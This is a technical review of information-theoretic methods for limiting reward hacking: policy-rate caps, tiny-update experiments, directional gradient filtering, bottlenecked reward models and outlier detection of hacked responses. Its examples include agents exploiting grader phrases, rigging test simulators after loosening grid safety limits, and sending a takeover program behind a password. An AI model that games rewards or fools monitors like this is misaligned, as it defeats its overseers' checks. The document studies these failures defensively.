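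Goldfeld and colleagues found that modest noise did little harm to a network that recognises handwritten digits. It made 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of 0.1 and 2,200 with noise of 0.5. Measuring the information still took many samples. In theory, estimating it to within about 0.8 nats in one of their small networks required 4 billion samples, although 4 million were enough in practice.

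The same difficulty affects policies. A robot controller that adds no noise to its continuous movements generally has an infinite policy rate. A language model that always gives its most probable response has a finite rate, but small changes to its weights usually leave every response, and therefore the rate, unchanged. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) identified this problem for information inside deterministic networks. The training objective is either infinite for almost all weights or piecewise constant, so it provides no useful gradient. Models that sample their responses at random avoid this problem.

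When the probabilities are unknown, researchers often train a second network to distinguish real pairs of inputs and internal states from shuffled ones, and estimate the information from how well it does so. Foresti and colleagues compared several such estimators with other kinds and found that none was best in every case. One basic obstacle they list is that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the true information.

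*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, 2025) shows that mutual information estimates can be reliable if a few hidden factors explain the dependence. But *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026) reports failures with only one such factor, a noisy signal placed in data with 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions. The estimators had 7,352 training examples and failed at both sizes, although a method with privileged information about the signal could recover it.

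### Training without an exact measurement

A developer can train a model to depend less on its input without knowing the exact rate. Leibfried and Grau-Moya trained simulated robots with a penalty based on a learned estimate of the marginal policy. Their agents were competitive with the standard methods of the time, and on a four-legged robot they did better than soft actor-critic, a leading method that uses an entropy bonus. *Robust Predictable Control* also trains agents to use few bits. It rewards them for visiting situations that their internal model predicts accurately, and finds that this changes their behaviour as well as their internal representations. Poole and colleagues suggest that the direction in which to change a model may be easier to estimate than the mutual information itself.

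Wang and colleagues changed how much their agents' reasoning depended on the prompt without putting mutual information into the reward. Ordinary training includes KL and entropy terms that act with similar strength on every prompt. If all attempts at a prompt earn about the same reward, those terms dominate the update and push the model towards reasoning that ignores the prompt. They ranked prompts by how much the reward varied between attempts and trained four models, each on a different quarter of the ranking. Dependence on the prompt and performance both fell steadily from the quarter with the most variation to the quarter with the least. When they trained only on prompts with more variation, a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on a box-pushing puzzle rose from 12.9% to 28.9%. They were trying to increase dependence on the prompt, but their result shows that training can shift it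 without measuring it exactly.

For a language model, a developer could subtract (1/β) × log[π(a|s)/q(a)] from the reward of each response, using the second model to supply q. Because the penalty comes from an upper bound, an inaccurate second model makes it too strict on average, never too lenient. This handles the measurement problem well, but it doesn't limit what the model computes internally, and a penalty mild enough to permit a million different answers still permits about 20 bits of information.

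Improving the second model also has a drawback. As q comes to resemble the agent's own marginal policy, the penalty stops discouraging exploits that work on every prompt. If a stock phrase fools the grader and q initially assigns it a probability of 2⁻³⁰, the penalty for always using it starts at 30 bits, then falls almost to zero as the second model trains on the agent's responses.

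## How much can an agent do with very few bits?

An agent needs some information about the world to steer the world better than a blind policy could, so a tight enough cap limits what it can achieve. But there is no general limit on how much a few bits can accomplish. A 50-bit password can open a channel that carries a million bits, and researchers have made a language model noticeably better at mathematics by training just 26 bytes of parameters. The safety proposal depends on the assumption that few bits mean little power, which is false wherever a few bits can give access to something much larger.

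### Steering takes information

The best support for the assumption comes from control theory. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measured control by how much a controller reduces the entropy of a system, meaning how far it narrows down the state in which the system ends up. They compared controllers that observe the system with blind ones, whose policy rate is zero. With S as the system's starting state, they proved that

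entropy reduction ≤ largest blind reduction + I(S;A)

Each bit of policy rate therefore lets the controller reduce entropy by at most one extra bit. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can flip it or leave it alone. A blind controller can't reduce the entropy, because the switch remains equally likely to be on or off whatever it does. A controller that sees the switch can flip it only when it is on, so that it always ends up off. This removes 1 bit of entropy and takes 1 bit of information.

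The limit follows from grouping occasions by the action the controller chose. Within each group, the controller behaves like a blind controller that always takes that action, but with a narrower range of starting states, so it can't reduce the entropy by more than the blind maximum. The grouping itself lowers the entropy of the starting states by I(S;A) on average, and adding the two amounts gives the limit. Recombining the groups can't lower the final entropy, so the limit also holds for all the occasions together.

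Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, also present the inequality as a minimum. A controller that reduces entropy by 3 bits more than any blind controller can must gather at least 3 bits of information. Controllers often use more information than this minimum. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, gives the example of a computer that picks a 5-bit string at random and resets it to zeros if the agent enters the same string. An agent that reads the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the entropy by 2.17 bits, from 5 to 2.83. A blind agent can reduce it by at most 1 bit, so the theorem shows only that the agent used at least 1.17 bits, although it used 4.

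An agent can also reach low entropy by always failing. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and an agent succeeds if it goes out with an umbrella when it is raining or without one when it isn't. Staying at home counts as a failure. An agent that checks the weather and succeeds 99% of the time leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether it will succeed. A blind agent that always stays at home is certain to fail, so it leaves none. The blind agent therefore has more control by Touchette and Lloyd's measure, and their theorem can't show that the successful agent looked at the weather.

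In 2026 a research fellow at Dovetail Research, a group that studies the theory of agents, generalised the theorem to deal with this problem. The new version uses KL divergence to measure how far the outcomes are from a chosen goal. If an agent always achieves the goal, its policy rate must be at least the smallest average divergence that any blind policy can reach. A similar minimum, with a correction term, applies to agents that sometimes fail.

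In the umbrella example, staying at home is now the worst policy. The best blind agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, so it succeeds half the time in any weather. Certain success would double that rate, a difference of 1 bit, so an agent that always succeeds must use at least 1 bit. For an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, the exact minimum from the rate-distortion formula is 0.92 bits.

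The fellow also gives an iterative method, similar in form to Blahut-Arimoto iteration, for calculating how close a blind policy can get to the goal. A designer could use it to find the minimum information needed for perfect success at a task, without examining any agent. A cap below that minimum would rule out perfect success, whether the goal was intended or an exploit. But the minimum is zero for an exploit that a blind policy can carry out.

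### A 50-bit password

John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, conjectured that observing n more bits gives an agent at most n more bits of control. To measure control, he imagined giving the agent a random goal and asking how much an onlooker could learn about that goal from the outcome. An agent that can bring about any one of eight outcomes on demand has 3 bits of control.

The discussion of his question produced a counterexample. Suppose a channel transmits a million-bit message if the sender also enters a randomly chosen 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs zero. An agent that can see the password controls a million bits, while one that can't has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of guessing it and so controls about a billionth of a bit on average. The message can be made longer without lengthening the password, so there is no limit to the control that 50 bits of observation can add.

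This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. Without the password, the output is almost certain to be zero, so its entropy is already very low. The password lets the agent choose a different outcome, and the theorem doesn't measure how important that choice is.

The million bits in the agent's message would count towards a rate cap if the message depended on what the agent observed. But if the agent always sends the same message, such as a program that takes over the receiving computer, its policy rate is only the 50 bits for the password, however long or harmful the program is. If the password also never changes, the agent can memorise it during training and enter it every time with a policy rate of zero.

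Even if the password changes, a cap far below 50 bits doesn't keep the agent out, because it limits only the average amount of information. By the rate-distortion formula, an agent capped at 1 bit could enter the right password about 2% of the time, whereas guessing would succeed about once in a quadrillion attempts.

The policy rate leaves out some knowledge, such as the memorised password. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much a policy can reveal about its environment. They assumed that, in an environment with n states and m actions, all possible rules for moving between states are equally likely. A deterministic policy that is optimal for some non-constant reward then carries exactly n × log₂ m bits of information about those rules. With 1,000 states and four actions, this is 2,000 bits,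 although the policy rate can't exceed 2 bits per decision.

A password has this much power only because somebody has built the system it unlocks. An agent in an empty grid world may find no such system, but an agent with access to bank accounts or administrator logins will find one.

### Retraining a model with 26 bytes

A small change to a pretrained language model can also bring out many abilities it already has. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small that change can be. They limited the size of the update that training makes to the model, which is a different quantity from the policy rate.

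Developers often save memory by leaving a model's weights as they are and training a small correction to them, called a LoRA adapter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, even the smallest standard adapter has about 3 million. The researchers' method, TinyLoRA, instead fixes a few random directions in which the weights can move, and training decides only how far to move along each. For a weight matrix W, the new matrix is

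W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V come from the original matrix, and the P's are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. Many layers can share the same numbers, so the total number of trained values can be as low as one.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, on 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems. They compared reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, with supervised training on written solutions:

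| Numbers trained | Size of the update | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 26 bytes | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 240 bytes | 95% | 84% |

Twenty-six bytes is 208 bits, so training could choose among at most 2²⁰⁸ different versions of the model. The policy rate is unrelated to this figure. If the model writes a recognisably different solution to each of the 7,500 problems, its policy rate is 12.9 bits both before and after training.

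The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. In a wider comparison, Morris and colleagues used scores from earlier work, where the same model already scored 88.2% on the grade-school problems before this training. Training 13 parameters raised this only to 91.8%. The average over six mathematics tests, most of them harder, rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% from training every parameter.

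Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed smaller updates to reach 95% of the performance of full training. Extrapolating well beyond the models they tested, Morris and colleagues suggest that models with trillions of parameters may need only a handful of trained numbers for many tasks. If so, a limit on update size would have to become stricter as models grow.

Qwen models also seem unusually responsive to training with so few numbers. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems before. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) repeated the experiment on more models. With four or fewer trained numbers, the accuracy of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models changed by at most 1.9 percentage points on the two main tests. Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training achieved much of the gain that a full-sized adapter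 gives, but the instruction-trained version gained at most 1.2 points.

Small updates also do well on another Qwen model, though with somewhat larger adapters. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) varied the rank of an adapter for Qwen3-8B. The rank determines in how many independent directions the adapter can change each weight matrix. Performance was broadly stable from rank 1 to rank 32, fell at 64 and collapsed at 128. All runs used the same training settings, so the larger adapters might have done better with settings tuned for them.

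### One bit per attempt

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of training to what the model has to absorb. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most 1 bit per attempt, and less when the result is predictable. If the model passes 91% of the time, each result carries 0.44 bits on average. Everything else in the attempt came from the model itself. Over many attempts, features of an answer that affect the reward are consistently associated with the same result, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out.

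A written solution contains far more information, including the author's wording and layout. Supervised training doesn't separate the details that matter from the rest, so the model is trained to reproduce them all. With only 26 bytes available, irrelevant details may take up much of the space. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis and note that the result might differ if supervised training used solutions written by the model itself.

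An update of 26 bytes was probably enough because the model already knew how to solve most of the problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that it had to change only its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. The limit of 1 bit per attempt doesn't explain the result. The model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems and went through the set three times, so the rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits, but the update could hold only 208.

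A small update limits overfitting. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to calculate guaranteed bounds on it. In a simple version, there are only 2²⁰⁸ possible updates, so few can look good on 7,500 training problems by luck. With 95% confidence, accuracy on the training problems is at most 10 percentage points above accuracy on new problems of the same kind. Like other limits on overfitting, this one doesn't protect against a consistent flaw in the program that checks the answers.

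### Choosing among things the model can already do

Other evidence supports the idea that reinforcement learning mostly selects from behaviour the model already has. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared three models with four versions trained from them with reinforcement learning. They had each original model solve mathematics problems and checked, at every token, whether a trained version would have given a different token a higher probability.

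At 1% to 4% of positions, the trained version preferred a token that the original model had ranked second to fifth. It preferred a token outside the original's top five at no more than 0.12% of positions. The changes occurred mainly where the original model was uncertain how to continue. In a 1,000-token solution, 1% is only ten tokens, but choosing each from five candidates allows nearly 10 million combinations, and an early choice can change the rest of the solution.

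When the researchers replaced the original model's token at each of these positions with the trained version's choice, accuracy rose to exactly the trained version's level. This was guaranteed, because both models always took their most probable token, so correcting every disagreement reproduces the trained version's answer word for word. A better test used only the original model's uncertainty to decide where to make replacements. Accuracy then matched the trained version's for one pair of models and came close for another, with replacements at no more than 8.3% of positions in any pair. Random replacements didn't help.

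Akgül and colleagues then obtained similar improvements without reinforcement learning. They took 1,000 attempts by the original model at 50 problems and trained an adapter to favour the uncertain choices that had led to correct answers over those that had led to wrong ones. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six tests from 35.1% to 47.2% and cost about $5. Two versions trained with reinforcement learning scored 41.0%, at an estimated cost of $600, and 48.5%, at an estimated $6,300.

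These experiments all rewarded correct answers, and the models became better at mathematics. They show that a small number of bits can change a large model's behaviour, but not that the model will use those bits to hack its reward. None of them tested a flawed grader, but if one rewarded long answers, the kind of style change Morris and colleagues describe might well be enough to exploit it.

The original model would also have to be capable of producing the exploit, even if only rarely. In Qwen3-4B, the test-function exploit was too rare to appear in any measured response before training, but training raised it to about half of responses. This result doesn't show how small an update would have been enough.

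### Limiting the direction of an update

If a small update can change a model's behaviour, its direction may matter more than its size. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took the change that reinforcement learning made to each weight matrix, kept only its largest single direction, and scaled that up to the strength of the full update. This recovered about 99% of the improvement in reasoning on average. The same method didn't work for supervised training, where the useful changes were spread over many directions.

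A single direction in a large matrix takes thousands of numbers to describe, which is far more than a few bits, but it gives designers something to control. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the main direction of change was more stable in an honest training run than in one where the model learned to hack. The similarity between the directions at steps 20 and 80, where 1 means identical, averaged about 0.8 in the honest run and roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run.

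Their method starts with a short period of supervised training on clean data. The researchers find the K largest directions in which this training changes each weight matrix's output, and treat them as trusted. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient G, which specifies how the weights should change, with

UΛUᵀG

where the columns of U are the trusted directions and Λ gives more weight to the larger ones. This removes any part of the gradient that would change the output in other directions.

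They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using mathematics problems with a loophole that let the model earn reward without solving them. They measured true reward on problems without the loophole:

| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
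| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With ordinary training, the model exploited the loophole almost fully within about 50 steps. Two methods that smooth training without controlling its direction delayed the collapse in true reward, but it still fell to zero by the second pass. With one trusted direction, the model didn't reach full exploitation within 400 steps. With five or ten, it reached it at about step 200.

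The table probably stops just before that point. Going by the batch sizes in the paper, two passes through the data take about 190 steps, so the figures for five and ten directions don't show what happened once hacking began. Removing part of each gradient may also delay hacking by slowing learning in general, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model's true reward peaked slightly higher than with ordinary training.

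The method also needs some examples from the start that the flawed reward hasn't affected. An exploit that changes the model's output in the same directions as honest learning would pass through the filter. The result is preliminary, since it comes from a workshop paper that tested one small model on one kind of loophole.

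## Would limiting a different kind of information work better?

Other limits fix some of the faults of a cap on policy rate, but none can make up for a badly wrong reward. A designer could limit what the agent learns about its environment, what a reward model retains about the responses it scores, or what the policy's internal state retains about each observation. Limiting what the agent learns covers exploits that it uses everywhere, which a rate cap permits. Limiting what the reward model retains has the most experimental support.

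| Where the limit goes | What it measures | What it can guarantee | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the environment | Bits about the environment and the reward that went into choosing the policy | For some proxies, a strong enough limit beats doing nothing | Useful behaviour that takes knowledge to find |
| The reward model | Bits about a response in the model's internal code | Less overfitting to preference data | Features that matter but seldom decide a comparison |
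| The policy's internal state | Bits about the observation in that state | A policy rate no higher than the limit | Details that honest reasoning needs |

### Limiting what the agent learns

A doctor who gives every patient the same sedative has a policy rate of zero, but first had to learn that the sedative scores well. Choosing it from five drugs because of its scores takes up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. A limit on learning would include those bits, as well as the 50 bits of a memorised password.

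Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a theoretical case for such a limit. They study a very capable agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy reward, where the reward depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about. They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best average true reward from a policy that uses no information about the environment or the true reward.
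- The primordial value is the best average true reward from a fully informed agent that maximises a reward unrelated to the true one.

A robot with an untrained neural network falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce the right images. Marklund and colleagues assume that the second baseline is far worse than the first, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

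Their main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as it does today. Suppose its reward depends on the number of power outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could fix this flaw in the reward once somebody noticed it, but there may be too many others to list in advance.

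### How many bits does a safe objective need?

The central theorem gives a minimum for the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward. If the agent's average true reward is to reach the threshold v, then

I(true reward; proxy reward) ≥ D(v‖u) / p

Here u is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of true reward at that baseline. D(v‖u) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. For each outcome, there is some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a fully informed agent could bring it about if it tried. The attainability p is the highest of these chances.

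A toy case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. Each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer must fix the proxy before learning which ones are. This is like dealing the outcomes at random into a million piles and then learning that only one pile is available. The agent takes the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that pile.

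For that outcome to be safe 90% of the time, the proxy has to put a safe outcome at the top of most piles. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 90% takes at least 8.5 bits per pile. Information about one pile doesn't help with another, so the proxy needs 8.5 million bits about the true reward. A person comparing two outcomes supplies at most 1 bit, so this would take at least 8.5 million comparisons. If attainability were one in a billion, it would take at least 8.5 billion. The toy case also assumes that a policy picked blindly is safe more than 90% of the time, so picking blindly is the better choice.

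The factor D(v‖u) in the theorem depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits are enough to pick one out, even if its full description takes terabytes. Marklund and colleagues therefore overstate what the theorem shows when they suggest that, for a real coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

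The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one blackout is bad would give no clue that a slightly different blackout is bad too. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes so that rewards are the same within each group and independent between groups. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the attainability of the easiest group to reach. They argue that p may hardly change, because similar outcomes may be either all attainable or all unattainable.

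But a broad group is normally easier to reach than any one of its members. An agent can't guarantee a particular sequence of readings from the grid, but it can probably keep the grid running much as before. If it could reach just one group half the time, the minimum in the example would fall from 8.5 million bits to 17. So the case for an impractically large number depends on how people's preferences generalise, which the theorem takes as given. The lower minimum wouldn't prove that a 17-bit objective is safe.

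Two further assumptions are that what the agent can attain gives no clue to what the designer wants, and that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest avoiding the second assumption by updating the objective as the agent acts, for example by having the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

### The Goldilocks theorem

If the objective is fixed and imperfect, the remaining option is to make the agent less capable. Marklund and colleagues model this with an agent that starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and then maximises

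λ × proxy reward − KL divergence from the starting mixture

where λ is the optimisation pressure. By the same identity as for rate penalties, the average divergence is at least as large as the information that the choice of policy contains about the environment and the proxy together. The penalty therefore limits what the agent can make use of, including knowledge behind a policy that ignores its observations.

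The "Goldilocks" theorem shows that for any positive number of bits K, some proxy with at most K bits of information about the true reward, combined with some λ above zero, lets the agent do better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

The proof constructs the proxy by multiplying the true reward by a number small enough to keep the information below K, then adding independent random noise to each outcome. It shows that true reward rises as λ increases from zero. For any proxy, this slope is the average covariance between proxy and true reward across the starting policies, and independent noise doesn't affect it. A real proxy's errors may not be independent. If policies that reduce outages also tend to loosen safety thresholds, the covariance could be negative, in which case even slight optimization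 pressure would lower the true reward.

The theorem also gives no guide to how much pressure is right, because it establishes only the direction of the first small step. The clinic with five drugs shows how much this leaves open. Suppose the doctor starts by prescribing at random and faces a penalty for departing from that, with β in the role of λ:

| β | True reward if the matched drugs are the exploits | True reward if the general remedy is the exploit |
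|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 6.9 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| No penalty | 0 | 1.00 |

A little pressure helps under both readings. Under the first, the best β is about 2.5, and the gain disappears entirely by 6.9. Under the second, any penalty reduces true reward. As with a rate cap, the survey scores aren't enough to determine the right value.

### Computing what is worth learning

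Blahut-Arimoto iteration can also limit learning directly. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, apply it to an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. The unknown environment E takes the place of the observation, and the agent computes a target action Ã that minimises

I(E;Ã) + β × average squared shortfall in reward

The first term is the number of bits the agent must learn to identify the target, and the second is the penalty for settling for less than the best. The policy update makes each action's probability proportional to its marginal probability times exp(−β × squared shortfall). As the agent gains experience, it recomputes the target from its current beliefs.

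Suppose a familiar drug scores 0.9, and one of 1,000 untested drugs scores 1 while the others score 0. Finding the perfect drug takes 10 bits of information, or 6.9 nats. Choosing the familiar one instead adds β × 0.01 to the objective. When β is below about 690, the target is the familiar drug, so the doctor has nothing to learn.

According to a survey by Arumugam and colleagues, an agent that chooses among n actions for T rounds loses at most

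√(2n × R(D) × T) + 2T√D

in total reward compared with always taking the best action. D is the average squared shortfall the designer will tolerate, R(D) is the information needed to achieve it, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If D is 0, only the first term remains. If D is 1, the agent need not learn anything, but the bound is then 2T, twice the most it could lose.

This guarantee is about the reward the agent receives, which in practice is the proxy. Settling for the familiar drug avoids the exploit if the untested drug scores highly because it is addictive, but if the familiar drug is a sedative, the doctor never looks for the cure.

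The calculation can also go wrong when the penalty is severe. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, simulated an agent with three actions whose rewards it estimated at about −1, 0 and 1, with considerable uncertainty. With a small information penalty, the agent explored, choosing each action with about the probability it assigned to that action being the best. With a moderate penalty, it always took the action that looked best, and with a very large one, it chose at random.

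Random choice can't be the true optimum, because always taking the best-looking action also requires no information and earns more. The likely cause is that the loop starts from equal probabilities and stops before it has converged. At the largest penalty tested, the loop would need about 46,000 rounds to put 99% probability on the best action. A designer who sets a large penalty to make an agent very cautious could therefore get one that acts at random.

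### Squeezing the reward model

A second approach limits the reward model instead of the agent it scores. Developers usually train this model on pairs of responses, with a label showing which one a person preferred. The model scores each response, and the probability it gives to the person's choice depends on the difference between the two scores. An ordinary reward model can use any feature of a response that helps it predict the labels, even one that correlates with them by accident.

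Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extend an earlier method of theirs called InfoRM, which adds an information bottleneck. The model first turns each response into a short code, a list of numbers with random noise added, and then calculates the score from the code alone. For each number, the model chooses a mean μ and a noise level σ, and training charges it

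½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats

The penalty on each number is the KL divergence of its distribution from a standard bell curve. If the number has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response, it reveals nothing about the response and the penalty is zero. If its mean is 2 for polite responses and −2 for rude ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is 2.3 nats. Training maximises the log-probability of people's choices minus a weight times the total penalty, so it keeps a feature only if the feature improves the predictions enough to outweigh its weighted penalty. The added noise also keeps the information finite, unlike in a deterministic network.

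The bottleneck should therefore remove chance patterns that help only slightly, but its objective doesn't favour removing a consistent bias in the labels. If people reliably prefer longer answers, length is a useful predictor that takes little information to encode. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) objects that general compression puts no explicit constraint on the biased feature. In practice, though, Llama2-7B wrote substantially shorter answers on two data sets when it trained on InfoRM's scores than when it trained on an ordinary reward model's.

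Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to choose between pairs of responses. Against an ordinary reward model with no KL penalty, InfoRM won 41% to 76% of comparisons on prompts about helpfulness and lost 9% to 20%, with the rest tied. A harder test is an ordinary reward model combined with a KL penalty, which already suppresses much of the hacking. The figures below are wins and losses against that combination. The last column adds a further penalty that Miao and colleagues derive from InfoRM's code:

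| Language model | InfoRM, helpfulness | InfoRM, harmlessness | InfoRM with extra penalty, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64% – 10% | 35% – 28% | 43% – 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% – 9% | 38% – 33% | 45% – 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% – 15% | 30% – 38% | 34% – 27% |
| Llama3-8B | 63% – 12% | 25% – 27% | 42% – 19% |

InfoRM was clearly better on helpfulness. On harmlessness, it lost more often than it won with two of the four models until the researchers added the extra penalty. They also found that, without the penalty, some hacking remained on harmlessness prompts.

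The reward models' accuracy is consistent with the bottleneck reducing overfitting. On data like the training data, InfoRM and the ordinary model were mostly within half a percentage point of each other. On Reward Bench, a test with different data, InfoRM was 1.2 to 3.8 points more accurate. This suggests that InfoRM generalises modestly better from people's labels, but it can't show whether those labels were right.

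### Detecting hacking in the compressed code

The compressed code also offers a way to notice hacking. Miao and colleagues compared each response's code with the codes of responses from the model before reinforcement learning. They measured the gap by Mahalanobis distance,

√( (s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m) )

where s is the response's code, and m and Σ are the mean and covariance of the earlier codes. With a single number, this is just how many standard deviations s lies from the mean. With several, it also allows for numbers that tend to vary together.

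Across all four models, responses that GPT-4 identified as hacking lay much farther out than normal ones. If the earlier codes follow a bell curve, the squared distance has a known distribution, so the researchers could flag any response that would be a one-in-a-hundred outlier. When they trained with an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged responses stayed low at first, then rose sharply. Developers could use that rise as a signal to stop training. The extra penalty in the table lowers the reward by a multiple of the distance.

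The pattern didn't appear reliably inside ordinary reward models, where outliers were often normal responses. Like the energy-loss results, it depends on which responses GPT-4 labelled as hacking. GPT-4 also judged which responses won, and the experiments didn't measure true reward. A form of flattery that was already common in the original model's responses would fall inside the normal cluster, and a difference that the bottleneck had discarded wouldn't show up.

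Compression can also discard something the task needs. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that InfoRM, with its recommended settings, suffered "a severe performance drop" in training on mathematics. The language model increasingly wrote incomplete solutions without the required box around the final answer, so the grader often couldn't find an answer. The bottleneck may have dropped information about the box because the box seldom determined which solution people preferred.

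More selective methods try to remove only the unwanted information. Li and colleagues train a second network to predict a named bias, such as length or flattery, from the reward model's internal state, and penalise the reward model when the predictions succeed. This targets the bias directly, but the designer has to know about it first, and avoiding that requirement is one of the main attractions of limiting information. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a method called CausalRM that separates the internal state into a part that reflects real preferences and a part that holds confounders such as verbosity. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that a similar separation is possible even without labels for the biases, if the data are generated in the way they assume.

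The data-processing inequality implies that none of these methods can put more information about the true reward into the proxy than the preference data contain. If Marklund and colleagues are right about how much information a safe objective needs, a cleaner reward model would still contain too little for a very capable agent.

### Squeezing the policy's internal state

The third approach puts a bottleneck inside the policy, so that it limits what a model retains from the 300-page contract and not just its yes-or-no answer. With T as the internal state and R as the reward, the information bottleneck objective is to maximise

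I(T;R) − w × I(S;T)

where w is the weight on compression. The first term favours a state that predicts reward, and the second penalises everything the state retains about the observation. Because I(S;A) can't exceed I(S;T), this also caps the policy rate, with the same guarantee about extra error and the same gap for exploits that work on every observation. The cap holds only if every route from observation to action passes through T. Otherwise the model could simply carry the details around the bottleneck.

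In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that compression can make things worse when the reward depends only on the final answer. They distinguish genuine reasoning from shortcuts, such as a familiar pattern that usually gives the right answer in training. If both earn the same reward, they argue, training will favour the shortcut because it is simpler.

Their first theorem assumes that, on the training problems, the reasoning doesn't help predict reward once the shortcut is known. It also assumes that the shortcut takes far fewer examples to learn than the reasoning does. The first assumption implies that an internal state containing only the shortcut can predict reward as well as any other state. By definition, such a state contains no further information about the reasoning.

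The theorem therefore proves that a shortcut solution exists. The claim that training will find it rests on the second assumption and an informal argument that training is biased towards whatever is easier to learn. Chen and colleagues call the bottleneck objective a "conceptual surrogate" for real training, and acknowledge that the argument weakens when the shortcut is hard to learn or the reasoning is simple.

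Even under these assumptions, an explicit bottleneck need not favour the shortcut, because the number of bits in a piece of information does not determine how easy it is to learn. For example, whether a long string contains an odd number of ones is a single bit, but it can be very hard to learn. The first word of a prompt may hold ten bits and is easy to copy. In the contract example, a bottleneck placed after the reasoning would treat careful reading and a guess from the wording alike, as a rate cap would. A bottleneck placed before the reasoning would favour whichever method needs fewer details from the contract, which could well be the guess.

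A second theorem gives a minimum error on new problems for a model that relies on a shortcut. If the shortcut works on a share η of problems and produces an average error of at least δ on the rest, the overall error is at least (1 − η) × δ. With a shortcut that works on 70% of problems and an average error of 0.5 on the rest, the minimum is 0.15, and more training data of the same kind won't lower it. The result again depends mostly on the assumption, in this case that the model relies entirely on the shortcut, because the rest is simple arithmetic.

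### Reasoning under changed rules

Chen and colleagues tested their account on 472 mathematics problems, each in a standard version and one with a changed rule. For example, if addition comes before multiplication, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 and not 14. They compared models trained on final answers with models trained on feedback about each step:

| Model | Feedback | Standard rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
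| Qwen2.5-3B | Final answer | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Each step | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Final answer | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Each step | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Final answer | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Each step | 47.8% | 36.8% |

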